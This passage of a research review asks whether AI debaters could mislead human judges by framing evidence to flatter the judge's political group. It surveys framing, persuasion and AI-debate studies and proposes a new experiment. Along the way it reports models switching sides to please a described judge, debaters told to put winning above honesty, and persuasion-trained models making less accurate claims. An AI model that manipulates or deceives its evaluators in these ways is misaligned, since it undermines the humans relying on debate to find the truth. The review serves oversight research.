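The sample leaned left, so the "conservatives" here are only mildly conservative. The estimates are for a person one standard deviation to the right of the average, or 4.4 on a scale where 4 is the middle and 7 is extremely conservative. The choice of baseline also matters, as it did for the geoengineering story. About a third of the 0.60-point advantage comes from conservatives being somewhat less favourable after the harm message than after reading about neckties.

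Feinberg and Willer also asked participants whether humans are causing global warming, a question of fact and so closer to what a debate judge decides. Conservatives' belief that humans are causing it was 0.64 points higher after the purity message than after the harm message, and 0.42 points higher than after the neckties. The coefficient linking conservatism to disbelief was 0.45 after the neckties and 0.24 after the purity message, so the purity message roughly halved the divide. But garbage in a forest is little evidence about what is warming the planet, so the change looks more like a push towards an answer (b in the formula for a judge's final odds) than a fairer weighing of evidence (g). The experiment cannot rule out that readers instead gave new credit to climate evidence they had met before.

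Part of the effect was associated with disgust, which conservatives felt more strongly after the purity message than after the harm message. Feinberg and Willer suggest that the effect may also have arisen because conservative readers took the writer for a fellow conservative, in which case the message would have worked partly as a source cue.

### Other issues, and how rarely people use the technique

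Two years later, *From Gulf to Bridge* (Feinberg and Willer, 2015) extended the idea to other disputes and to liberal readers. The table gives three of its experiments, each with 258 to 306 people. All three measured support on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column shows how much more support the reframed argument produced than the usual one among the readers it was meant for.

| Position | Usual argument | Reframed argument | Intended readers | Extra support (95% interval) |
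|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act | Health coverage is a right | Uninsured people mean more disease | Conservatives | 0.38 (0.03 to 0.72) |
| High military spending | The military unites the nation | The military helps poor people reach equal standing | Liberals | 0.52 (0.18 to 0.86) |
| Same-sex marriage | All citizens deserve equal treatment | Same-sex couples are patriotic Americans | Conservatives | 0.58 (0.18 to 0.98) |

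The intervals are wide, and the first nearly reaches zero. The marriage experiment also included a neutral article on the history of skiing. Conservatives supported same-sex marriage 0.52 points more after the loyalty argument than after that article, so the usual argument's failure does not explain the whole difference.

Liberals who read the fairness argument for military spending became more likely to agree that the military reduces inequality, which partly explained their greater support. The argument had given them a reason to support the policy. An identity-affirming frame gives readers no reason to believe a factual claim, so the success of moral reframing does not guarantee that identity-affirming framing would work.

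Human advocates seldom argue this way. Feinberg and Willer asked 93 liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, and offered entry in a draw for a $50 bonus if the argument was persuasive. Only 9% appealed to a value that conservatives hold more strongly than liberals do, while 34% contradicted one. Of 84 conservatives writing to persuade liberals that English should be the official language, 8% appealed to a liberal value. The writers may not have understood the other side's values, or may have disliked endorsing them. A language model can use any group's moral vocabulary on request, so whatever keeps people from using the technique would do little to restrain an AI debater.

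### Replications and message tournaments

Several early follow-ups agreed with Feinberg and Willer, including a Turkish experiment that reproduced the purity result. Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023), in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?*, review this work and test separate messages about loyalty, authority and purity. In a pilot with 96 readers, 64% to 70% matched each message to the right value from six options, so the values came across clearly. In the main study, 705 American adults read one of these messages or an ordinary environmental message. None of the three did better than the ordinary message at narrowing the political gap in people's intentions to conserve or their willingness to receive more information.

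An influential 2016 paper by Wolsko and colleagues reported that patriotic appeals narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives on the environment. *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (Voit, Twardawski and Fischer, 2026) repeated that work with methods registered in advance. The replication failed, according to the entry *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* in FORRT's catalogue of replications. Appeals to conservative values did not bridge the divide in attitudes or intentions in either of two studies.

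Larger trials have provided more support for the purity message but less for the explanation of why it works. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tested ten well-known strategies against each other on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points. ScienceUpFirst's summary lists the appeal to keep American land pure among the more effective messages, and a summary on Fabio Giglietto's website puts its effect on concern about climate change at about 2.5 points, the largest of the ten.

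However, Voelkel and colleagues found that persuasiveness varied little between Republicans and Democrats. If the purity message worked because conservatives care especially about purity, it should have moved Republicans more. Perhaps most people dislike the thought of filthy land and water, whatever their politics.

Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) ran an even bigger tournament, *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, with 17 interventions and 31,324 Americans. Feinberg and Willer helped design one intervention, which described America's natural monuments as sacred and asked participants to write about whether the monuments should stay pure. Compared with no intervention, it raised financial advocacy, a combination of donating to climate groups and promising to leave banks that fund fossil fuels, by 6 percentage points. The increase among Republicans was 7 points (95% interval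 2 to 11), while most of the other interventions had limited effects on them. This is evidence that the message works on Republicans, but the effect is too close to that in the whole sample to show that it works better on them than on other people.

In the same tournament, a patriotic message that presented protecting the environment as preserving the American way of life raised the odds of writing to one's representative by 27%. About 41% of the control group wrote a letter, so this increase would bring the figure to roughly 47%.

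No message in Voelkel and colleagues' tournament increased donations, but the purity intervention in Goldwert and colleagues' tournament raised them by 7% of the maximum possible gift. The writing exercise may explain the difference, since people who have just explained why nature is sacred may feel obliged to act on it. A debate judge who only reads a transcript would not do this exercise.

Much of the conflict between these trials comes from their different controls. The purity intervention did better than no intervention, and Feinberg and Willer's reframed arguments did better than arguments from the other side's values. Kim and colleagues compared their messages with an ordinary environmental appeal that did not rely on any of the three values, and found no advantage. Their comparison is the most relevant to AI debate, because the judge will hear arguments for both answers anyway, and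 a debater considering a frame needs to know what it adds to those arguments. But their messages were short, and a longer or better-written one might have done more.

Moral appeals in general seem to have modest effects. *Forced to Face the Truth*, by Frohly, Galbiati and colleagues, combined more than 400 studies of moral reminders, which encourage people to behave well but aren't necessarily matched to their values. The average effect was 0.24 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 59th, and 12% of the studies found a significant effect in the wrong direction.

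### Matching the person instead of the party

All these messages rest on a guess that a conservative cares most about purity, loyalty or authority. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (*Red, blue, and morally alike*, 2026) asked participants directly what they valued. Across three experiments with 3,455 people, most liberals and most conservatives valued care and compassion most. This is compatible with moral foundations theory, since conservatives can value purity more than liberals do and still put it below compassion.

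Messages written around each person's actual top value modestly increased climate concern and support for climate policy among both liberals and conservatives. Messages based on a wrongly assumed value backfired among moderates and conservatives. A debater that knows only the judge's party could therefore do worse by appealing to that party's supposed values than by not appealing to values at all.

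In a dissertation that includes a meta-analysis of 604 experiments on matching messages to people's motivations, Joyal-Desmarais similarly argues that a message succeeds by fitting what a person wants and avoiding what they oppose. On this view, knowing someone's motivations should help a persuader more than knowing their age or sex. Much of the personal data that is easiest to give a language model is the less useful kind, such as age or sex.

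### Self-affirmation before political messages

In self-affirmation exercises, people write about something they value before they see the evidence. The exercises are meant to make them less defensive. Early experiments seemed to confirm this for political topics, but many were very small. One set, on the September 11 attacks and abortion, had 35 to 43 students per experiment.

*Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (Lyons, Farhart and colleagues, 2021) pooled the work of eight research teams, with about 8,300 participants in total. In 2018, Lyons had asked other researchers for unpublished studies, whatever their results, and the project included every study offered. The outcomes included belief in conspiracy theories, dislike of the other party, and judgments of fact, such as whether the number of jobs or the average global temperature had been rising.

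The theory predicts a benefit only for people who feel threatened, such as strong partisans or those who dislike what the evidence implies. Lyons and colleagues therefore measured how much more the exercise helped these people than others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the pooled estimate was 0.00, with a 95% interval from -0.011 to 0.006, so any average benefit was unlikely to exceed about 0.01.

Asking for unpublished studies may have turned up more failures than a fair sample would, because journals tend to prefer positive results. The outcomes also varied widely, and the teams applied the method to new questions instead of repeating earlier experiments exactly. Even so, an effect that eight teams could not find is unlikely to be both large and dependable. Self-affirmation may also backfire. In an earlier British experiment that Lyons and colleagues cite, it made people with pro-environmental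 views more constructive about the environment and people with the opposite views less so.

The result is a problem for the simplest account of identity protection, in which a general feeling of threat makes people resist the evidence, but less so for Kahan's version. The refinery worker in Oklahoma City may feel better about himself after writing a page about how much he loves his family, but his coworkers will still shun him if he voices worry about global warming. An affirming frame is meant to remove this conflict between accepting the evidence and keeping his standing with his coworkers, which the writing exercise leaves in place.

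Lyons and colleagues' null result is therefore not direct evidence against identity-affirming framing, but it does mean that support for the framing has to come from experiments on the framing itself, not from research on self-affirmation. It also suggests that a writing exercise for judges would be a poor precaution in AI debates.

### Language models that know their reader

A language model can write a different campaign message for each of thousands of readers, whereas a person has to choose one version for all of them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested whether tailoring makes arguments more persuasive. They had 900 people debate a short proposition online, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity,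 education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

Participants who debated GPT-4 with the data had 81.2% higher odds of ending up agreeing more with their opponent (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%) than those who debated a person without it. If the two opponents would otherwise be equally persuasive, this means GPT-4 with the data would be more persuasive about 64% of the time (plausible range 56% to 72%). GPT-4 without the data was not significantly more persuasive than a person.

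Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. In two preregistered experiments, a language model argued against participants' political views using a generic message, a message customised to their traits and beliefs, or a conversation. Every approach changed attitudes compared with a control group, but neither customisation nor conversation was much more persuasive than a single generic message.

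The largest trial also found little benefit from personal data. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about British politics. Vargiu and Nai, in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, count more than 91,000 conversations on 707 issues in the trial. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation, which lasted two to ten turns. Giving the models information about the participant added less than one point to their persuasive effect.

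Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the models to use various persuasion strategies. The most effective was to supply as many facts and as much evidence as possible, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for a basic instruction to persuade. Moral reframing, which appeals to people's values, did significantly worse than the basic instruction. The same models used both strategies, so the study directly compares appealing to people's values with giving them information.

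The information did not have to be true to persuade people. Further training for persuasion made models as much as 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

All these effects are large by the standards of political campaigning. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes a separate experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of a political advertisement. Similar chatbots moved people by about 10 points in Canada and Poland. The models in these trials are now old. Vargiu and Nai report that persuasiveness rose by about 1.6 points with every tenfold increase in a model's computing power, so newer models are probably more persuasive overall, though this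 does not show that they gain more from personal data.

### Why personal data seems to help in some trials and not in others

The trials measured different things, so their results conflict less than they appear to. Salvi and colleagues' headline figure compares a model that had personal information with a person who did not, so it combines the benefit of the data with any advantage GPT-4 has over people without it. Argyle and colleagues compared customised and generic messages from a model, and Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with and without personal information. These comparisons isolate the effect of the data, which was small in both trials.

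The units also exaggerate the contrast between an 81% increase in odds and a gain of less than one point. The odds describe how often people moved further towards the opponent's side, while the points describe how far they moved on average. Many small movements could therefore produce a large increase in the odds but a small average gain. Salvi and colleagues also divided their 900 participants among twelve conditions, so their estimate is imprecise. Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 participants and could detect a difference of a fraction of a point.

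Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 just six facts about each person, and only political affiliation reveals much about the person's group. The model had to guess which arguments that person might like. If Reinero and colleagues are right that party is a poor guide to a person's top value, many of those guesses would have been wrong, and some could have backfired. A model given each person's values, or the policies each person hated, might have gained more. But Argyle and colleagues did give their model some of the participants' beliefs, and it still gained little.

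A model without a file on someone can still adapt to them during a conversation. If a participant replies that carbon taxes punish working people, for example, the model can address that objection next. A file therefore adds less in a conversation. An adviser in consultancy could likewise infer the judge's loyalties from the judge's questions. Judges who only read a finished AI debate reveal nothing to the debaters, so giving the debaters information about the judges in advance might make more difference.

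None of these trials recorded whether a model used personal data to flatter the reader's group or to tailor the message in other ways, such as picking an example from the reader's line of work, using simpler words, or choosing facts that answered a likely objection. Salvi and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that identity-affirming framing works. The framing could still work when a debater uses it well, despite the small effects in the other two trials.

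The small effects are still informative. In Kahan and colleagues' experiments, losses in one group cancelled gains in another, but a personalised model can avoid this by giving each person a congenial version of the message. If a skilful persuader could use group loyalty to influence people strongly on most political issues, knowing people's politics should have increased the models' effect by more than a fraction of a point.

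### Opinions about policy and judgments of fact

A judge in an AI debate usually has to decide what is true, but these trials measured other things. Salvi and colleagues mostly asked people what society should do, Hackenburg and colleagues asked how much people agreed with political opinions, and Goldwert and colleagues counted donations, letters and promises. The results could overstate the danger to AI debate, because a judge who is trying to be accurate may notice that an appeal to values is irrelevant to a question of fact.

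The danger could also be greater on factual questions, where judges often have no settled view to defend. In the Zika experiment, the charged stories changed how dangerous people thought the virus was but not their support for policies. Results on policy questions therefore do not provide even a rough upper limit for effects on factual questions.

The trials that measured beliefs about facts or trust in experts mostly found small effects or none. The main exception is Feinberg and Willer's purity message, which had a sizeable effect on conservatives' belief in human-caused warming, but only about 100 people saw each message in that trial. In Voelkel and colleagues' much larger tournament, messages about the scientific consensus did most to increase belief that the world has warmed over the past century. *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026)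 reports that even the best of them moved that belief by only a few percentage points. According to the summary on Giglietto's website, the largest shift was 3.1 points, about 14% of the gap between the parties.

A frame could also work by making people trust the experts behind the evidence, so that they credit more of it. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*, a research plan, cites a 2025 test of this by Gligorić, Van Kleef and Rutjens. Messages tailored to American conservatives did not change their trust in scientists.

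The consensus messages worked because agreement among experts is evidence, which gave people a reason to believe the claim. Hackenburg and colleagues' models also did best when they supplied information, even though some of it was false. A debater trained only to win might therefore earn more reward from invented or misleading facts than from appeals to the judge's group, at least on ordinary political questions. It could also combine the two by choosing facts that seem to support its answer and that the judge's side already likes to cite.

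## AI debates before judges whose beliefs are known

AI debates on settled factual questions have an opposing debater and a correct answer, and most trials of value-matched messages had neither. In two studies, researchers held such debates before people whose beliefs they had recorded. In a third, researchers told the debaters about a judge who disagreed with them. How relevant the results are to identity-affirming framing depends on whether the debaters knew the judge's beliefs, whether those beliefs were tied to a group, and whether anyone recorded how the debaters framed their evidence.

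### Judges with mainstream and sceptical views on COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The sceptics thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks do not work. The judges decided whether claims about the disease were true. The claims came from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones, and another was that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure.

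Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for three rounds, citing sources that the judge could not open. The judge could question them after each round. Judges gave a verdict before and after each of 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions. The table shows how often their verdicts were right.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
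| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Its final advantage over consultancy was large among mainstream judges but not statistically significant among sceptics.

In the study's consultancy sessions, judges ended up agreeing with the lone adviser 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. When the adviser was wrong, mainstream judges who had started with the right answer abandoned it in 61% of sessions, compared with 39% for sceptics. Stubbornness alone does not explain this difference, because sceptics who started with the wrong answer switched 72% of the time when the adviser was right, nearly as often as mainstream judges (78%).

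Consultancy also left judges with misplaced confidence. The Brier score measures the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335.

Differences between the judges weaken the comparison between debate and consultancy. The debates came after the consultancy sessions and included only 51 of the 68 judges, chosen for thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. These judges had more practice and may have been better at following an argument. They probably did not know much more about COVID-19, since they were only slightly more accurate before the debates than the full group had been before consultancy.

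Group loyalty may also have played little part. Rahman and colleagues recruited people by their beliefs about the pandemic, which in the United States often go with political loyalties, but few Americans have any stake in whether men produce more antibodies than women. The two groups were almost equally accurate at the start, which suggests that most of the claims did not divide them. A better test would separate claims whose true answer supports sceptics' views from those whose true answer supports mainstream views, and check whether debate corrected each group's errors even when the truth favoured the other side.

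Even on these claims, debate worked less well on confident judges. Judges who were wrong and at most 40% confident switched to the right answer in 62% of debates, compared with 33% for those who were wrong and more than 70% confident. A judge defending a position that matters to their group may well be confident.

### What the debaters tried

The debaters in the human sessions knew nothing about the judge beyond what the judge's questions revealed. Their instructions stated that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty", so they had permission to manipulate. Rahman and colleagues had two AI models rate the transcripts for a list of persuasion strategies. Both models detected the use of conflicting evidence in 67% of cases. Building rapport, encouraging empathy and telling stories were rare.

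This is mildly reassuring, but the same instructions asked for a scholarly tone and told the debaters that the quality of their evidence was crucial. The debaters were also prompted rather than trained on the judges' verdicts, so they could not learn which remarks win votes. The strategies that Rahman and colleagues name do not include identity-affirming framing. Rapport is the closest, but a debater can make a finding more welcome to free-market readers without being friendly.

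In a further experiment that came closer to the tactic, Rahman and colleagues replaced the human judges with persona judges, copies of GPT-4o told to judge as a person with a stated background and beliefs. Each persona was based on a real participant and included age, income, religion, politics and answers to 13 questions about COVID-19. The debaters received this profile in one condition, with advice to use it "to your advantage", and no information about the judge in the other.

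The persona judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters had the profile and 77.3% when they did not. Rahman and colleagues test both figures against the human judges' 70.1%, but not against each other. If each figure comes from about as many debates as the human one, a 5-point gap could easily arise by chance, so the 1.2-point difference is very weak evidence that the profile affected accuracy. The profile could have raised accuracy slightly or lowered it by a few points.

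The result still counts somewhat against the worry, since accuracy did not collapse when debaters knew the judge's politics and were told to exploit them. But both debaters had the profile, so each could have offset the other. The version of the instructions with the profile also had stricter rules about citing evidence than the version without it, and it penalised repetition. These differences might have improved the debates and hidden some harm. The count of persuasion strategies covers the human sessions, so it cannot show whether the informed debaters flattered anyone.

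Debate beat consultancy with every type of judge that Rahman and colleagues tried. They suggest repeating the test with human judges whose profiles the debaters can see.

### Debaters that choose the side the judge would favour

Rahman and colleagues assigned each debater a side. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) let debaters choose their side, and found that what the debaters knew about the judge affected their choice. The study used 145 questions without an agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. In one, a scientist must decide whether to keep working on an invention after realising that the military will probably use it for mass destruction.

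The researchers first asked four AI models for their own answers and kept only the questions on which every model gave the same answer after rewording. They then told a model that it had to convince a judge, described the judge in a way meant to clash with the model's earlier answer, and asked which side it wanted to defend. For example, a model that had put duty above retribution might face a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice.

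All four models switched sides much more often with a description of the judge than without one (p < 0.0001 in both debate and consultancy). OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o switched more often in debate than in consultancy, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did the opposite.

Switching was a sensible way to follow the models' instructions to win, and it need not involve any falsehood when a question has no correct answer. On a factual question, the same habit would lead a debater to defend a false answer if the judge preferred it. In the original design of AI debate, each system states its own answer, so both could choose the one that suits the judge and leave the other undefended. Carro and colleagues avoided this by automatically giving the opponent the opposite side.

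The experiment did not test whether choosing the judge's side works, because the verdicts came from another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to stay objective, instead of from the described judge. The descriptions covered a judge's character and values, which need not be those of any group, and the researchers recorded which side the models chose, not how they framed it. The results showed that the models would adapt to the judge, which is a precondition for identity-affirming framing, but they could have done so without that framing.

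However, models won more often when they defended their own earlier answers, so a debater that abandons its view to please the judge might argue less persuasively. Carro and colleagues take this result as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side whoever argued it in about 85% of repeated debates. The judge may well have shared many of the debaters' moral views, since developers train such models in similar ways. If so, a debater defending its own answer was often defending the judge's answer too.

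This explanation fits a separate comparison in which another model rated individual arguments and found those that went against the debater's own view clearer and more relevant. The advantage in the debates therefore probably did not come from better arguments. If it came from agreeing with the judge, then switching sides for a vindictive judge, as some models did, would have improved their chances of winning.

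### Mistaken beliefs about technology

In 2026, Carro and colleagues returned to human judges and factual questions. They ran several experiments, with 507 people in total, on ten technologies and discoveries, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that humans have built reliable supersonic aircraft or that they have not. They then answered a narrower question on the same topic, read a debate about it between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again.

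Among the 92 people who read a debate and answered on their own, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Nineteen people switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and four switched from right to wrong. Among the 80 people in consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, with 16 people switching to the right answer and 18 to a wrong one, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

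These results are encouraging but less decisive than they look. The debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. The 9-point difference in the groups' final accuracy is within the margin of error for groups this small.

Accuracy rose most among people who began with the wrong general belief, from 20.0% to 44.4%, compared with a rise from 61.7% to 70.2% among those who began with the right one. Neither change is statistically significant on its own after correction for the number of tests. If the pattern is real, debate can weaken a mistaken belief. Most people who started with one still gave the wrong answer at the end.

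Combining verdicts helped more. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes, giving more weight to confident voters. Group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, or from 43.1% to 62.5% when votes counted equally. The researchers formed the groups afterwards from existing answers, so the members never met. In a separate condition, people who discussed the debate with each other became more confident but no more accurate.

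The groups' starting beliefs still mattered a lot. After the debate, weighted voting was correct 86.1% of the time in groups where most members had started with the right general belief, and 44.4% of the time, up from 19.4%, in groups where most had started with the wrong one.

Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics on which people would hold weak beliefs. Changing one's mind about such a topic, such as whether supersonic airliners once flew, carries little social risk. They left politically divisive topics for a separate paper, partly because those often lack a checkable answer. The debaters did not know what the judges believed, and the judges could not reveal their beliefs by asking questions because they read finished transcripts. The researchers did not measure framing. Their results show that debate can correct ordinary ignorance, which is probably easier to correct than a belief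 that a group treats as a sign of loyalty.

### Persona judges as stand-ins for people

Persona judges would make it cheap to test many frames, which is expensive to do with thousands of people. They would also let developers train debaters against a simulated range of human judges. Both uses depend on the personas making the same mistakes as the people they imitate, for the same reasons.

Rahman and colleagues' persona judges were more accurate than the people they imitated, which makes them less suitable as stand-ins, since a judge meant to think like a COVID-19 sceptic should share the sceptic's errors. GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time, so adding human beliefs, half of them sceptical, apparently made the model more accurate. The instructions may explain part of this, because the persona version instructed the judge to treat evidence as verified only if it came with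 a source, and the version without a persona did not.

Individual verdicts did not match well either. In debates, the persona judges agreed with their human counterparts on 66.1% of verdicts. Two judges who are right 70% and 78% of the time would agree on about 61% of true-or-false questions even if their mistakes were unrelated. GPT-4o without a persona agreed with the humans slightly more often, at 67.9%, although its lower accuracy would produce only about 58% agreement if its mistakes were unrelated to theirs. Personas therefore did not help to predict verdicts in debates. In consultancy, they raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%, so they may capture something about how people respond to a lone adviser.

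Carro and colleagues offer a more direct comparison because they gave AI judges the same mistaken general beliefs that some of the people held. The table shows how accurate these judges were before and after reading debates.

| Judges starting with the wrong general belief | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
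| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |

In debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, as people did, but Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 became more committed to the error. Anyone who used those two as stand-ins for human judges would wrongly conclude that debate entrenches false beliefs. In consultancy, Claude Sonnet 4 judges with the wrong belief improved from 11% to 21%, while people who started with the wrong belief got slightly worse, so using Claude Sonnet 4 as a stand-in would make consultancy look more helpful than it was for people.

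A model that holds on to an assigned belief may just be following instructions. Carro and colleagues told the AI judges to answer from the assigned perspective but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, and they acknowledge that these instructions could conflict. People can reject evidence out of loyalty or distrust, which the model may not have.

AI judges without an assigned belief often answered correctly before the debate, which left little room for improvement. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant. None of the three small open-weight models improved significantly, and one, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

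Giving a model a social identity does not reliably give it the matching beliefs. Carro and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of the three small models to resemble a type of person. They expected an atheist biologist to know the facts about new technology, and a Christian conservative or someone afraid of flying to get them wrong. This produced the intended belief only 58% of the time, against 50% by chance. Stating the belief directly in the prompt raised the figure to 76%. The method also relies on the researchers' guesses about what each type of person thinks, so a persona judge could reproduce a stereotype of a group instead of how its members actually reason.

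AI judges also have prejudices from training. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues tested models on 27,756 persuasive arguments. The models scored bare assertions that matched their trained beliefs higher than well-made arguments against those beliefs, even when told to judge only the rhetoric. This resembles belief bias in people, and it means that a model playing a hierarchical individualist might still favour whatever its developer trained it to believe. A debater that learned to persuade such a judge would be learning what works on the developer's model, and the same framing might not work on an actual hierarchical individualist.

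AI and human judges can also differ in confidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), AI judges were overconfident and human judges were underconfident on the same transcripts. This would matter for any scheme that weights votes by confidence. These are all older models, and newer ones may imitate people better, but accuracy alone cannot show that they do.

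A stronger check would test whether persona judges reproduce the results of known experiments on identity-protective cognition. For example, models playing hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians should respond to the geoengineering and emission-limits stories in opposite directions, and by about as much as people did. Because the models may have been trained on the published results, researchers would need new topics and new human data.

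### The missing experiment

None of these three studies tested human judges with debaters that knew the judges' group and framed evidence to suit it. The closest test used AI judges and did not record whether the debaters framed evidence this way. An experiment could fill this gap by using scripted debates first and then live ones.

The scripted stage would use factual questions with known answers. Some should already divide political groups, such as questions about climate data, and others should be as neutral as Carro and colleagues' questions about technology. Judges would complete the two worldview scales some days before the debate, so that answering them does not remind judges of their loyalties just before they read it. Judges would then answer a question and rate their confidence, read a debate, and answer again, with a small reward for a correct answer.

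Every version of a debate would contain the same evidence and differ only in one remark on each side. The computer would assign the version at random.

| Version | Remark from the true side | Remark from the false side |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Neutral | Neutral |
| Frame for the truth | Suits the judge's group | Neutral |
| Frame for the falsehood | Neutral | Suits the judge's group |
| Frames on both sides | Suits the judge's group | Suits the judge's group |
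| Mismatched frame | Neutral | Suits the opposing group |

The main outcome would be the share of correct verdicts. The worry gains support if judges are less accurate than in the baseline when the false side's remark suits their group. The mismatched version is needed to show whether identity is the cause. It probably is if a remark about bold new technology misleads mainly hierarchical individualists and a remark about curbing industry misleads mainly egalitarian communitarians. If the technology remark misleads both groups equally, it is just good rhetoric.

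Testing the frame when the debater arguing for the correct answer uses it would show whether the tactic can also help judges. Suppose judges are 70% accurate in the baseline, 76% when the true side uses the frame, and 64% when the false side does. The frame would then help either side equally. If the figures were 76% and 69% instead, the frame would mostly help judges accept correct answers they had been resisting, and banning it could do more harm than good.

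Such a study would have to be much larger than the existing ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 65%, it would need about 1,400 independent verdicts for each version. For a fall of 8.6 points, as in Liu and colleagues' rewritten debates, about 470 would be enough. Carro and colleagues had 92 people in their main debate condition. If each judge reads several debates, the study would need more verdicts, because one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other.

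Scripted remarks can show that the tactic works, but not that a debater would discover it. In the live stage, researchers would train debaters on human verdicts and give only some of them each judge's worldview scores. Readers who did not know which debaters had the scores would then count the remarks in the transcripts that make an answer more welcome to one group without adding evidence. Matching consultancy sessions, in which the AI has no opponent, would show how much difference an opponent makes.

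The most worrying result would be that debaters who know the judges' beliefs use more identity-affirming remarks as training goes on, and that judges become less accurate, particularly on questions that had not been divisive before. If the remarks became common but accuracy held up, the tactic would be doing little damage. There would be much less reason to worry if the scripted remarks had a negligible effect, say a loss of accuracy confidently below 3 points, and trained debaters also stuck to the evidence. A null result from the scripted stage alone would be weaker evidence, because a debater with thousands of attempts might write a more persuasive remark than the researchers did.

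## Whether an opponent or the rules of debate would cancel the frame

In most of the framing experiments, no one challenged the frame. For example, when people read that geoengineering could solve the climate problem, no one told them that this had no bearing on whether the study was sound. A debate opponent has a reason to tell the judge this. But even if the opponent completely removes the frame's influence, the judge still has the loyalties they brought to the debate.

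### Experiments with competing frames

Political scientists have tested competing frames mainly on policy questions. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), Sniderman and Theriault asked people whether to let an extremist group hold a rally. Stressing free speech raised support, and stressing the risk of violence lowered it. People who heard both arguments tended to side with whichever value they already cared about more. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Chong and Druckman varied the strength of the frames. Equally strong frames tended to cancel each other out, while a strong frame usually beat a weak one, even if people saw the weak one more often.

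Nisbet, Hart and colleagues (2013), in *Attitude Change in Competitive Framing Environments?*, cite both works as evidence that one-sided experiments exaggerate the power of framing. They also cite a review in which only about 12 of 379 articles on framing (3.2%) examined competing frames. In their own experiment on climate policy, they expected competition to weaken framing but found the reverse.

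They surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans, then surveyed them again about four weeks later after showing some of them 45-second videos. 594 people completed both surveys. Some people saw one video supporting government action, which emphasised either environmental disaster or national security. Others saw one of those videos and another warning about the economic costs of action, in random order. A control group saw no video. All the videos had the same narrator and none named a sponsor, so source cues are unlikely to explain the results. People who saw two opposing videos found them about equally credible.

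People who saw only the national security video ranked security as a more important consideration than the control group did, but people who also saw the opposing video did not. The environmental video produced the same pattern, so the frames cancelled out in this respect. Attitudes to climate policy, however, shifted only among people who saw both sides, and the shift depended on how open-minded they were. According to Ohio State's *Changing minds about climate policy can be done sometimes*, open-minded people were willing to consider the benefits of change, while closed-minded people focused on its dangers and were more likely to support the status quo.

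This result is tentative because only about 200 people saw both sides, and answers to the three questions measuring open-mindedness were not very consistent with one another (a reliability of 0.60, where 1 is perfect). It still counts against assuming that an opponent makes a judge's own leanings matter less. Seeing both sides may have prompted people to compare costs with benefits, and their dispositions may then have influenced which seemed larger.

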